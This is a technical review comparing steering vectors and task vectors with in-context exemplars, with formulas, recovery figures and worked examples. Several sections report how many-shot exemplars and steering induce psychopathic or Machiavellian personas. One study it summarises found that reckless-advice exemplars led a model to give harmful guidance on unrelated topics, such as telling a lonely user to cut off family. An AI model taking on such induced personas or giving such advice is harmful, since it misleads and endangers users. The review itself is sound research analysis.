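| Exemplars (N) | No steering | a·m = 2 | a·m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The persona takes over where the log-odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

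N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, the crossover is at (6 − a·m)² exemplars, so the persona takes over at 36 exemplars without steering, at 16 when a·m = 2, and at 4 when a·m = 4. The first two units of steering replace 20 exemplars and the next two replace only 12, because steering replaces the later exemplars first, and these carry less evidence than the early ones. Steering against the persona raises the crossover, to 64 exemplars when a·m = −2.

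The curve also makes the recovery ratio misleading for personas. In the example, 128 exemplars without steering give a probability of 99.5%. A vector used alone with a·m = 4 gives 12%, a recovery of 0.12, and at twice the strength it gives 88%, a recovery of 0.89. Measured in log-odds, the two strengths recover 0.35 and 0.71 of what the exemplars add. A single recovery figure for a persona therefore mostly reflects where the chosen strength falls on the curve, so it would be better to report the figure at several strengths or compute it from log-odds.

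Bigelow and colleagues found that with large prompts, the persona's answers were near their maximum at every vector strength in the working range. Adding the vector therefore gains almost nothing for a practitioner who can use 128 exemplars, though it might help a lot for someone who can use only eight.

### How well the formula fits

The formula has four free parameters (a, b, γ and α). They were fitted separately for each persona and model to 725 averages, one for each combination of prompt size and strength. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover point, the correlation was 0.97. The corresponding correlations were similar for two other small models, at 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 on both for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers also ran the experiment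 on Llama-3.1-70B.

Those correlations are high partly because the researchers left out three neighboring strengths at a time, so they mostly predicted points that lay between points they had already used. Every prompt size also appeared in the fitting data, and they never tried to predict the effect of, say, 128 exemplars from the results for 32 or fewer. Correlation also ignores consistent errors, so a crossover estimate that was always double the true value would still correlate perfectly. The fit is to averages over 100 random sequences, so it doesn't show how far the result for one particular draw of exemplars might be from the average.

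Still, four numbers account for a large grid of results, and the formula also fit other kinds of behavior. For traits that the models show more readily, such as an interest in science or music, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off sooner. In another test, the model labelled the sentiment of sentences from financial news after the researchers had rotated the three labels, so that each took another's meaning. The correlation there was 0.96, but the model needed substantially more exemplars than it did for the personas. The crossover will probably come later for a behavior that contradicts what the words in the prompt normally mean.

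Narcissism was the hardest of the five personas to induce. Small amounts of steering had less effect on it, and the crossover came later. Bigelow and colleagues suspect that its questions carry a weaker signal of the trait, which would hamper both prompting and steering. If so, a steering vector doesn't make up for examples that show the target behavior poorly.

The formula fails outside the working range. At large strengths, the probability of the persona's answer fell back toward 50%, or chance, even with 128 exemplars in the prompt. The working range was about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Steering had no clear effect on one further model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Perhaps no single direction captures how that model represents the personas, or perhaps difference of means is the wrong way to find the direction.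 The researchers tried no other way of building vectors.

They also raise the possibility that a model doesn't represent some concept at all, in which case no amount of steering could change its belief in it. That matters for the office manager, because she isn't in the model's training data. Ruthless people appear in thousands of novels, so exemplars of a ruthless persona only have to indicate which familiar character to play. The office manager's style may be a blend of familiar traits, each with its own direction, or it may include habits that the model has to learn from the emails themselves. The formula has only two options, the persona and everything else, and it doesn't predict how many exemplars a new character would need.

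Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) more directly challenge the assumption that steering adds the same push in every context in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction that pushed the model toward answering Yes to factual questions when nothing else was in the prompt. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After that conversation, the same push moved answers to questions about chakras toward No, which means that a in the formula had changed sign. After a different conversation, about whether the model is conscious, the push worked much as it had before.

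So the constant push may be a fair approximation for a prompt full of yes-or-no questions but a poor one elsewhere, and even if it holds in one long context, it may not hold in another. Model size may matter too. When Lampinen and colleagues compared three Gemma models, the internal directions changed most in the largest and hardly at all in the one with 4 billion parameters. The main results of Bigelow and colleagues come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

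### Vectors recorded after many exemplars

Bigelow and colleagues found that a vector recorded after 128 exemplars was weaker when they tested the psychopathy questions on Llama-3.1-8B, although it should be strong if that many exemplars make the persona almost certain.

The ordinary vector comes from activations recorded while the model reads a single question and its answer. For the many-shot version, the researchers put up to 128 answered questions before that one and recorded activations at the same place. Adding the first of these exemplars made the vector much longer and abruptly changed its direction. As they added more, the vector kept growing slowly in most layers, and its direction drifted toward that of the 128-exemplar vector.

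A longer vector has a stronger effect at the same strength setting, so the researchers scaled every vector to the length of the single-question one to compare only their directions. At equal length, all the many-shot vectors steered less than the single-question vector, although the effect recovered slightly as the number of exemplars grew. A user could increase the strength of a many-shot vector to make up some of the difference, at least until steering broke down.

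Bigelow and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and don't explain it. The subtraction may be responsible. If the same persona exemplars come before both the Yes and the No, whatever they add to both activations cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between an answer that continues the pattern and one that breaks it.

An invented example with two numbers shows how this could work. The first number represents the persona, and the second represents "this answer fits the ones before it". With no exemplars, the persona's answer gives (4, 1) and the other answer gives (0, 1), so the vector, which is the difference between them, is (4, 0) and has a length of 4. After 128 exemplars, the first number is high for both answers. They might give (8, 7) and (6, 1), making the vector (2, 6), with a length of 6.3. Scaling it down to a length of 4 gives (1.3, 3.8), so the persona component has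 fallen from 4 to 1.3.

This would explain the extra length, the abrupt change of direction and the weaker effect, though not the slight recovery with more exemplars. It would also be easy to check by recording the activation just before the answer, once after 128 exemplars answered in the persona's way and once after the same 128 questions answered in the ordinary way, and subtracting one from the other. The persona would then differ between the two sides, so it would not cancel. Ye and colleagues found that the most useful signal lies just before the behavior begins, which is a reason to expect a stronger vector from this method.

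Work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests another explanation. If the meaning of a direction changes as the context grows, a vector recorded after 128 exemplars may suit only activations that follow a similar context. It would then work best in long prompts, where the persona is already near its maximum and any benefit is hard to see. No experiment has tested either explanation yet. For the manager, putting more emails before the one she records from may lengthen the vector without improving it.

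### From Yes and No to open-ended answers

Bigelow and colleagues measured only the probabilities of Yes and No, so their score doesn't capture refusals, muddled replies or answers that ignore the persona. It also doesn't show whether a model that answers Yes to "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" would act ruthlessly.

Steering that looks effective on questionnaires can have little effect on free text. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also applied its vectors for the Big Five personality traits to open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a difficult decision, and the steered answers hardly changed. The researchers suggest that personality may show only subtly in such scenarios, or that the scenario may override the vector, as it did in their multiple-choice test when the prompt included a description of a character. They judged the outputs by inspection,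 so they could have missed a small effect.

A shifted score can also hide a model that has stopped working. Suppose a strongly steered model gives 200 answers, only ten are readable, and nine of those ten show the trait. The trait score is 90% because it counts only the readable answers. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) therefore also reports the share of all answers that are coherent and follow the instructions, which would be 5% here.

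In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest recent test of whether exemplars affect answers to unrelated questions. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight exemplars, each a user's question answered with reckless financial advice, and then asked it 64 open-ended questions, most of them unrelated to money. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They repeated this with ten separate sets of exemplars, and again with reckless advice on extreme sports.

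The model's answers were misaligned 30.6% of the time after the finance exemplars and 32.3% after the sports exemplars. To check that the effect extended beyond the exemplars' subjects, Liu and colleagues also looked at only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or law, where the rates were barely lower, at 28.6% and 31.4%. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for instance, the model advised the user to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which condition they came from found nearly the same rates as the judge model.

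Eight exemplars on one subject can therefore shift a model's character on others. But the effect depended heavily on how the exemplars appeared in the prompt. When the same eight answers were presented as excerpts from documents to consult, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal directions changed far more after a conversation in which the model had played a part than after a story on a similar theme. In both cases, the text had the most effect when it looked like the model's own past behavior. If this extends to style, which nobody has shown, the manager should present her emails as replies the model has already written, not as reference material.

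The effect depends heavily on the model. With the finance exemplars, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.6% of Kimi K2.5's. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from these three, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of about 9%. A series of open models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 exemplars.

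More exemplars didn't help the behavior spread. With one set of finance exemplars on Gemini, the rate was about 40% at two, four and eight exemplars, 27.4% at 16, 9.4% at 32 and 7.8% at 64, whereas the rate for yes-or-no personas rises with N. Liu and colleagues report that refusals became more common as the prompt grew. A Yes-or-No score leaves refusals out. They add that a single set of exemplars can't separate the effect of the number of exemplars from that of their content or the prompt's length.

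A second possible reason is more speculative. Two exemplars about money fit "reckless about everything" and "reckless about money" almost equally well. After 64 exemplars that are all about money, the narrow reading looks more likely, since exemplars of a generally reckless adviser would have covered other subjects by then. If models generalize this way, adding exemplars on the same subject would make the behavior narrower, and someone who wants a persona to hold on every subject should vary the subjects of the exemplars before adding more.

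Liu and colleagues also tried describing the persona instead of showing it through examples. In a run with one fixed set of finance exemplars, eight exemplars produced 41.4% misaligned answers, and a written description produced 68.8%. On sports, the figures were 23.4% and 42.2%. Recklessness is easy to describe, and for a trait like that, a description can elicit the behavior more effectively than a handful of examples.

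Persona scores also depend on how strongly the test questions invite the persona. Chen and colleagues published sets of questions designed to draw out particular character traits alongside *Persona Vectors* (2025). On 35 questions from those sets, the finance and sports exemplars produced misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time, about twice the rate on the original questions.

After fine-tuning, a persona seems to spread to new subjects more predictably. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained model shows a persona on the subject it was trained on with how often it does so on other subjects. When both rates are converted to a scale based on the bell curve, the points fall along a straight line across several model families. This result is for fine-tuned models, and the falling curve on Gemini is a reason not to assume that examples in a prompt follow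 the same line.

Liu and colleagues ran one steering test on this kind of spread, using the open model gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction in the activations that appeared when the model was following reckless text, but not when it was only reading such text or following safe text. The direction carried over from finance to sports, but it didn't control the behavior. When prompts asked the model to continue the reckless pattern, 20.3% of answers were misaligned without steering, and pushing the activations further along the direction lowered the rate to 9.4%. With neutral prompts, the rate stayed at 0% despite the steering, so the vector's recovery is zero if the neutral prompt is the baseline. The direction came from a more elaborate subtraction than an ordinary difference of means, and the prompt contained an instruction as well as examples, so a difference-of-means vector might do better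 when compared with a prompt that contains only examples.

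## Replacing demonstrations with a task vector

Researchers extract a task vector from a model's activations while it reads exemplars of a task, which papers on the subject usually call demonstrations, then use the vector in place of the exemplars. In the persona experiments, vectors were mostly used alongside exemplars, but here the prompt contains no exemplars. Nearly all the published scores compare the vector with a prompt of eight to thirty exemplars, so a high recovery means less than it would against a many-shot prompt.

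### From the end of a prompt to a new question

Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced the idea in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). If the task is naming capitals, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Someone writes a prompt that lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a dummy question, "Peru:".
2. The model reads the prompt, and software records the activation of the last token at one layer. The model is about to answer at this point, so the activation reflects what the exemplars have in common.
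3. The model then receives only "Kenya:". At the same layer, software replaces the activation of the last token with the recorded one.
4. The remaining layers compute the answer. They can still find out which country the question is about, because the word "Kenya" sits at an earlier token that nobody changed.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, use a version that adds a vector instead of replacing the activation:

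v = last-token activation after the exemplars − last-token activation without them

Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) refined the idea in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Each layer contains many attention heads, which gather different information from earlier tokens. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads that matter most for the task. Researchers find those heads by changing one head's output at a time and measuring how much the model's answers change.

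Neither method trains anything, but both require choosing a layer, and a function vector also requires a search for attention heads. Like the difference-of-means vector, they are therefore partly optimized.

### In-context vectors

The exemplars for an in-context vector are pairs, such as a rude sentence and a polite rewrite of it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, run the model on each sentence separately and record the last token's activation at every layer. They subtract the activation of the original from that of the rewrite, which gives one difference dᵢ per pair. The vector is the direction h, of length 1, that maximizes

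(1/k) Σ (h·dᵢ)²

where k is the number of pairs. They add it at every layer and every token, multiplied by a strength, and then rescale each activation to its original length so that later layers receive numbers of a familiar size.

The differences between the office manager's three emails and their generic counterparts are (3, −1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). The direction that maximizes the formula is (1, 0), which represents her clipped manner and is the same direction that the difference of means gave. The paper describes the calculation as finding the main direction of a covariance matrix, which normally involves subtracting the mean first. Subtracting it here would be a mistake, because it would leave (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), whose main direction is (0, 1), the talk of invoices. The formula also gives h and −h the same score, so the user has to check which way the vector points.

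Most of the tests used three to five pairs. According to the paper, in-context vectors beat both ordinary prompting with examples and LoRA training on safety, style transfer, role-playing and formatting. In sample outputs for Shakespearean English, Falcon-7B turned "Have you killed Tybalt?" into "Hast thou killed Tybalt?" with examples and "Hast thou slain Tybalt?" with the vector. When the task was to make "you don't deserve any animals!" positive, the examples produced "you do deserve animals!" and the vector produced "You are a wonderful person and a great pet parent," which is more positive but hardly a paraphrase.

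A vector can beat five exemplars more easily than it seems, because the user can increase the strength of the vector but not of a five-shot prompt. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a strong vector can beat a handful of exemplars and still add almost nothing to a prompt with 128. This may partly explain the results on style, though the formula comes from work on yes-or-no personas.

### Implicit in-context learning

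The best-documented recovery figures come from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, whose method is called I2CL. It works as follows:

1. The model reads each exemplar separately, and software records what attention and the MLP produce at the last token in every layer.
2. Averaging over the exemplars gives two vectors per layer, ā for attention and m̄ for the MLP.
3. For a new question, every layer normally adds its own attention output a and MLP output m to each token's activation. I2CL instead adds λ₁ā + β₁a and then λ₂m̄ + β₂m.
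4. Gradient descent sets the four multipliers in each layer, using 100 passes over the same exemplars to make the correct labels more probable.

I2CL requires some optimization because of the last step, but not much. For Llama2-7b, the main model, it fits 128 multipliers in total, which takes a minute or two on one GPU.

They tested the method on nine classification datasets: three on film-review sentiment (SST-2, SST-5 and MR), two on topics (AGNews and DBPedia), and one each on question types (TREC), emotions (EmoC), hate speech, and subjective versus objective sentences (Subj). The prompts and vectors used the same exemplars, five per label, except for DBPedia, where memory limits reduced this to one. Each task therefore had 10 to 30 exemplars. Each test had 500 questions, and the scores are averages over five random draws.

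| Llama2-7b | Average accuracy | Recovery | Recovery without Subj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 58.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt with the exemplars | 76.4% | 1 | 1 |
| I2CL | 75.1% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Task vector | 66.2% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| In-context vector | 64.4% | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The last column leaves out Subj because exemplars in the prompt hardly helped there. They raised accuracy from 51.4% to 52.6%, while I2CL raised it to 73.8%, a recovery of about 19. Much of I2CL's apparent parity with the prompt comes from this one dataset. On the emotion dataset, where exemplars helped most, recovery was 0.65.

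An older model, GPT-J, gives a similar picture. I2CL averaged 68.07% and the prompt 68.14%, for a recovery of 0.99. But the exemplars lowered accuracy on three of the nine datasets, and on the other six recovery was 0.74. On Llama3-8B the two methods also tie. (The printed averages for that model, 81.26% and 81.18%, don't match the individual scores, which average about 72.2% for both.)

A few-shot prompt is also a weak baseline. On TREC, I2CL scored 78.6% and the few-shot prompt scored 77.3%, for a recovery of 1.05. Bertsch and colleagues reached 90.0% on TREC with a long-context version of Llama 2 and many more exemplars. Using that score in the denominator would cut recovery to 0.71. The two studies used different test questions and different versions of the model, so 0.71 only roughly indicates how much the choice of prompt matters.

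When Li and colleagues only added the vectors, without rescaling the model's own outputs, accuracy was 63.6%, a recovery of 0.30. So most of the gain came from the rescaling, which ordinary steering lacks. They also tried giving the exemplars random labels. Computing the vectors from these exemplars barely changed accuracy (74.4%), but fitting the multipliers to random labels lowered it to 46.9%, well below zero-shot. The averaged vectors evidently carried little information about which label goes with which text.

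They also tried using the vector together with the prompt instead of replacing the prompt with it. Across eight datasets, the combination scored 82.0%, compared with 75.2% for the prompt alone. Much of this gain again came from Subj. Excluding Subj, the gain is about 2.4 points.

### Precise tasks and changes of manner

Function vectors and in-context vectors come from different lines of research, which tested them on different tasks. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested both on the same tasks in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, mainly with Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four tasks had precise answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalizing a word. Two required a change of style: rewriting toxic sentences politely and continuing a negative sentence in a positive tone.

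Function vectors were clearly better on all four precise tasks. In-context vectors were better on both changes of manner, and on tone the function vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. However, the effects of in-context vectors varied greatly with the choice of exemplars, even when the number of exemplars and the strength were the same. In-context vectors could also damage fluency, at strengths that varied widely between tasks.

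Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength and number of exemplars for in-context vectors on each task but did no such search for function vectors, which gave in-context vectors one advantage in the comparison. Function vectors also did up to 21% better on changes of manner when the researchers added them at two middle layers, so their usual position seems to suit only precise tasks.

Function vectors did well on tasks where a few heads had a large effect on the answer, such as naming capitals, and poorly on tasks where no small group of heads did, such as removing toxicity. So a writing style may involve too many parts of the model for twenty heads to capture. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither vector can currently replace exemplars in general. They compared each vector with the model without exemplars, so the experiment shows where each vector fails but not how much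 worse it does than a prompt with exemplars.

The in-context vector is the obvious candidate for the manager, who wants the model to write in a particular style, but it is sensitive to the choice of exemplars, which is a bad sign. One person's style is also a much more specific target than politeness.

### What a fixed vector cannot look up

The main reason to expect a task vector to lose something is that it is the same for every question. If the exemplars are questions answered in French, a model that already knows French only has to find out that French is wanted, and a fixed vector can supply that. But if the exemplars are 200 rows of a made-up table that gives each employee a four-digit code, and the question is a name from the table, the model needs a different code for each name. A fixed vector is less likely to supply those codes, which appear only in the exemplars.

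An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how a fixed push can produce different correct answers. For the film reviews in SST-2, they constructed a vector whose only purpose was to raise the scores of the words "positive" and "negative" together. At most layers it worked about as well as a vector trained for the task. With invented scores, where the word with the highest score wins:

| Review | Vector | Best other word | "positive" | "negative" |
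|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | None | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Praise | Adds 4 to both labels | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Criticism | None | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Criticism | Adds 4 to both labels | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The model could already distinguish praise from criticism, but it lacked the information that it should answer with one of the two labels. A related result is consistent with this. Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on SNLI, a true-or-false inference task, to six other datasets. It scored 46.2% on RTE, which has the same two labels, and at most 1.3% on the other five.

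With the table of codes, the model has no such hidden preference to bring out. Without the exemplars, every code is equally likely for every name, and making all 200 more likely by the same amount leaves them tied. This is an inference from the film-review results, as none of these studies tested a table of arbitrary facts.

A prompt can do better because attention weighs the exemplars differently for each question. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give an exact formula for what exemplars do to one attention head:

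output = w·u + b

Here u is the head's output with the exemplars hidden, w is the share of attention that remains on the question, and b is the information the head collects from the exemplars, weighted by the attention each one gets. For the codes, b should point mostly to the code in the matching row. Suppose 90% of it does, in a table with only two rows:

| Question | Push toward Alder's code | Push toward Birch's code |
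|---|---|---|
| Alder, exemplars in the prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Birch, exemplars in the prompt | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either name, average of the two as a fixed vector | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With 200 rows, the fixed vector would push toward each code with a strength of 0.005. Averaging does no harm for French, because b points toward French for every question.

According to Xiong and colleagues, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that added task vectors can express only rank-one predictors. A rank-one predictor has the form y = a(b·x), where x is the input and a and b are fixed vectors. Every output therefore lies along a, and the input changes only its size and sign. Such a predictor can sort reviews along one scale, but it can't map 200 names to 200 unrelated codes. The proof supports the argument but doesn't settle what a vector can do in practice,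 because a real model has further layers that process the result.

In their matching theorem, Zhu and Zhu construct the vector for one question, then work out which other questions it still fits. Suppose an attention head represents each question by 128 numbers. If the prompt adds one token and the vector changes one token, the question can vary in at least 126 independent directions without spoiling the match. Each extra prompt token can remove a direction, so 128 prompt tokens can leave none. The manager's folder has about 80,000 tokens. The theorem's condition guarantees a match but isn't necessary for one, so a vector could still come close. But in tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow with the number of tokens.

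A vector has plenty of room for the table, since 200 four-digit codes take about 2,700 bits and 4,096 16-bit numbers hold over 65,000. But the model has never learned to unpack a table stored this way. Fixed vectors can still sometimes convey an arbitrary rule. Li and colleagues made up a task in which random letter strings, special characters and numbers were labeled A, B and C. I2CL scored 86.5% on it, compared with 66.2% for the prompt and 32.6% for zero-shot. The task had only three categories, which the model could presumably tell apart already, and the fitted multipliers could help link each one to its letter. A few broad rules may therefore survive compression even though a long list of separate facts would not.

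Most writing falls between French and the table of codes. The manager writes clipped sentences in all 200 emails, so averaging should preserve that habit. But if only three of the emails refuse a request, they contribute 1.5% of the average, and her way of refusing will hardly register in the vector. With the emails in the prompt, a model that has to write a refusal can attend to those three. The evidence that many-shot gains in classification come from look-up makes this loss more plausible, but nobody has measured it for style.

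### Training the vector

One reply is that the usual vectors are poor because of how researchers extract them. Yang and colleagues trained a vector instead of extracting one. They added it at one layer and used gradient descent to adjust its numbers to maximize the probability of the correct answers to labelled questions.

The tests used Llama3.1-8B on seven tasks: capitals, first letters, antonyms and four classification datasets. At the middle layer, the extracted task vector averaged 37.8% accuracy and the function vector 37.3%, while the trained vector reached 83.5%. A prompt with eight exemplars scored slightly under 80%. Extracted vectors work better at earlier layers, but the trained vector was ahead at every layer. Adding the trained vector to the eight-exemplar prompt raised accuracy to 84.6%, whereas adding the extracted vectors lowered it.

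So on these tasks a single vector can match a few-shot prompt, and the weakness lies in how the vector is extracted. The result doesn't rebut the look-up argument, because the tasks use facts already stored in the model, such as the capital of Kenya and the opposite of "hot". The trained vector is also optimized on labelled questions, so it should be compared with a prompt that contains all of them. An eight-shot prompt is a fair substitute only if the training used about eight questions.

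Yang and colleagues also tested a task closer to a persona, in which the model had to favor immediate rewards over long-term ones in written answers. A judge model rated how well the answers reflected this preference, and those produced with the trained vector scored higher than those produced with the exemplars. This result is encouraging for broad dispositions, which a fixed vector should be well suited to producing.

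### Task operators

Xiong and colleagues reply by changing the form of the intervention to a task operator that keeps both parts of the formula w·u + b. They run the model with eight exemplars on 32 more questions without answers, record w and b at every head, and average each over the questions. Then they remove the exemplars and apply the averages to new questions. Since w multiplies the head's current output u, the size of the change depends on the question.

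They compared it with other vectors on four models, using the same eight exemplars for the prompt and every vector. This makes it a matched comparison, though a few-shot one. For Llama3.1-8B, the scores give these recoveries:

| Task | Zero-shot | Eight-shot prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word to French | 1.6% | 71.1% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
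| Singular to plural | 10.9% | 82.8% | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Letters to capitals | 0% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 48.4% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 37.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 37.9% | 80.1% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

In-context vectors scored close to zero-shot on almost every task. The zero-shot scores in the first five rows are low because the prompt contained no instruction, only the words "Input" and "Output" around the question. In those rows, much of the exemplars' benefit came from showing which task to perform, and a vector can carry that information.

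Xiong and colleagues argue that fixed vectors fail when the output depends closely on the input, as when reversing a sequence. The results in the table generally fit this explanation, but on Qwen3-8B, a function vector recovered 0.74 of the gain on the task of removing duplicates. That model may have a routine for the task that a fixed vector can activate.

Part of the operator's advantage also comes from acting on more tokens. The task vector and the function vector act only on the fixed words around the question, while the operator also acts on the tokens of the question and answer. When the researchers restricted the operator to the fixed words on Qwen3-4B, its accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 39.1% to 7.8%.

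None of these tasks tests look-up, because the exemplars never contain the answer to the test question. The operator would probably fail on the table of codes as well, since averaging b over 32 questions mixes up the rows, as a fixed vector does. The average works in these experiments because b barely changes from one question to the next. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its direction was nearly constant (an average cosine similarity above 0.9) at 92% of the places measured. Measuring how much b's direction varies between questions on a table of codes, or on a folder of emails, would show with little effort how much look-up the task involves before building a vector.

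The operator counts as unoptimized by the standard used here. It uses no gradient descent and has no layer or strength to choose, so it needs less tuning than the difference-of-means vector. But it needs the 32 extra questions and access to the inside of every attention head. It is also much bigger than a steering vector, with separate numbers for every layer and for several types of token.

### Steering only the first tokens

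Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering uses the ordinary difference-of-means vector but adds it only over a short span, sometimes a single token, starting at the end of the prompt. When they added it once at the end of a request for drug-synthesis instructions, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and refused without further steering.

Across four models and five tasks, steering one or five tokens often kept most of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. When the target was the format of a final answer, early steering still worked after the model had written out its reasoning. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering was stronger on safety and on leaving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering helps most when the request goes against the model's default behavior, since models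 tend to box mathematical answers.

This would matter to the manager, whose style presumably goes against the model's habits too. However, the tests used control prompts, such as a formatting instruction, so they don't show how the vector would compare with 200 emails. The method needs no gradient training, but the researchers chose the strength on a separate set of questions, and the number of tokens also has to be chosen. Stopping early also can't add anything the vector lacks, which might include her way of refusing requests.

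### When the exemplars do not fit

A vector has a clearer advantage when there are too many exemplars for the context window. In-context vectors and I2CL both process each exemplar separately, so the window doesn't limit how many can contribute. Li and colleagues tested I2CL with up to 1,000 exemplars per label and report that it did not get worse as they added more. When the exemplars were placed in the prompt instead, accuracy peaked at around five per label.

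That early peak reflects the setup more than it reflects many-shot prompting. The original Llama 2 has a context window of 4,096 tokens, and on some of these datasets even 20 exemplars per label would exceed it. The long-context version that Bertsch and colleagues tested did not level off on TREC until about 12 exemplars per label. With a window as small as the original's, a vector may well be the best way to use a thousand exemplars, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat a prompt that could hold them all.

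Xiong and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison with many exemplars. On Llama3.1-8B, they increased the number of exemplars for the prompt, the task vector and the operator on the three letter-sequence tasks. The task vector improved only slightly on capitals and reversal and stayed far behind the prompt. The operator first improved and then got worse on reversal and removing duplicates. They argue that this happens because more exemplars leave less attention for the question, which shrinks w toward zero and makes small errors in it matter more. If each exemplar draws a quarter as much attention as the question does, w is 1/3 with eight exemplars and 1/17 with 64, so an error of 0.02 grows from 6% of w to 34%.

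They solved this by splitting the exemplars into batches of eight, computing an operator from each batch and averaging the operators. Accuracy no longer fell as they added exemplars, and with 64 exemplars, the averaged operator removed duplicates more accurately than the 64-shot prompt. This is a good result for an unoptimized method, but it comes from one small model and a synthetic task. The test had only 128 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of over four points. Averaging should make it harder to preserve anything that appears in only a few exemplars, such as the manager's three refusals.

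Earlier work applied similar ideas to images. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) extended task vectors to models that read images as well as text, and Xiong and colleagues follow it in averaging over several sets of exemplars. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a method for answering questions about images, optimizes a vector for each layer by gradient descent.

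*Adaptive Task Vectors* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses the look-up problem more directly by training a small language model to generate a new vector for each question. Xiong and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B on removing duplicates. Its accuracy was 3.1% after training on eight exemplars, 15.6% with 32 and 26.6% with 128. With only eight exemplars, the task operator scored 17.2% and a plain prompt scored 24.2%. The trained system therefore needed 16 times as many exemplars to score slightly higher than the plain prompt.

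## How many examples a steering vector needs and how often it fails

Nearly all the scores so far are averages over many test questions, and an average can rise even when a method makes some answers worse. Tan and colleagues therefore measured the effect of steering on each question. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviors and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For several behaviors, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

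Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors are unreliable and tested whether other kinds of examples give better vectors. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added an experiment on how many examples a vector needs. Both used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, one for each behavior. For example, one question in the dataset on short-sighted choices offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the target answer is to take the 10 dollars. Each vector was computed from 250 questions and tested on 500 others, with a strength of 1 at layer 13.

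### Seven ways to build the vector

A difference-of-means vector needs a target prompt and a contrasting prompt for every question. The researchers made the two differ by filling in the answer (short-sighted in one, patient in the other), by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, or by adding five exemplars that showed the behavior or its opposite. These can be combined in seven ways:

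| Text before the question | Answer after the question | Where they recorded the activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Filled in | At the answer |
| Instruction | None | At the end of the prompt |
| Five exemplars | None | At the end of the prompt |
| Instruction | Filled in | At the answer |
| Five exemplars | Filled in | At the answer |
| Instruction and five exemplars | None | At the end of the prompt |
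| Instruction and five exemplars | Filled in | At the answer |

They compared the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 0) and (3, 4), it is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. Random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

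For the same behavior, vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were almost unrelated. All seven types raised the average log-odds of the target answer, and none was clearly best. Behaviors that responded well to one type of vector usually responded well to the others. This agreement was much weaker for individual questions, where the effects of the vector from five exemplars without a filled-in answer correlated negatively with those of several others. A question that one vector pushes the wrong way may therefore respond correctly to another.

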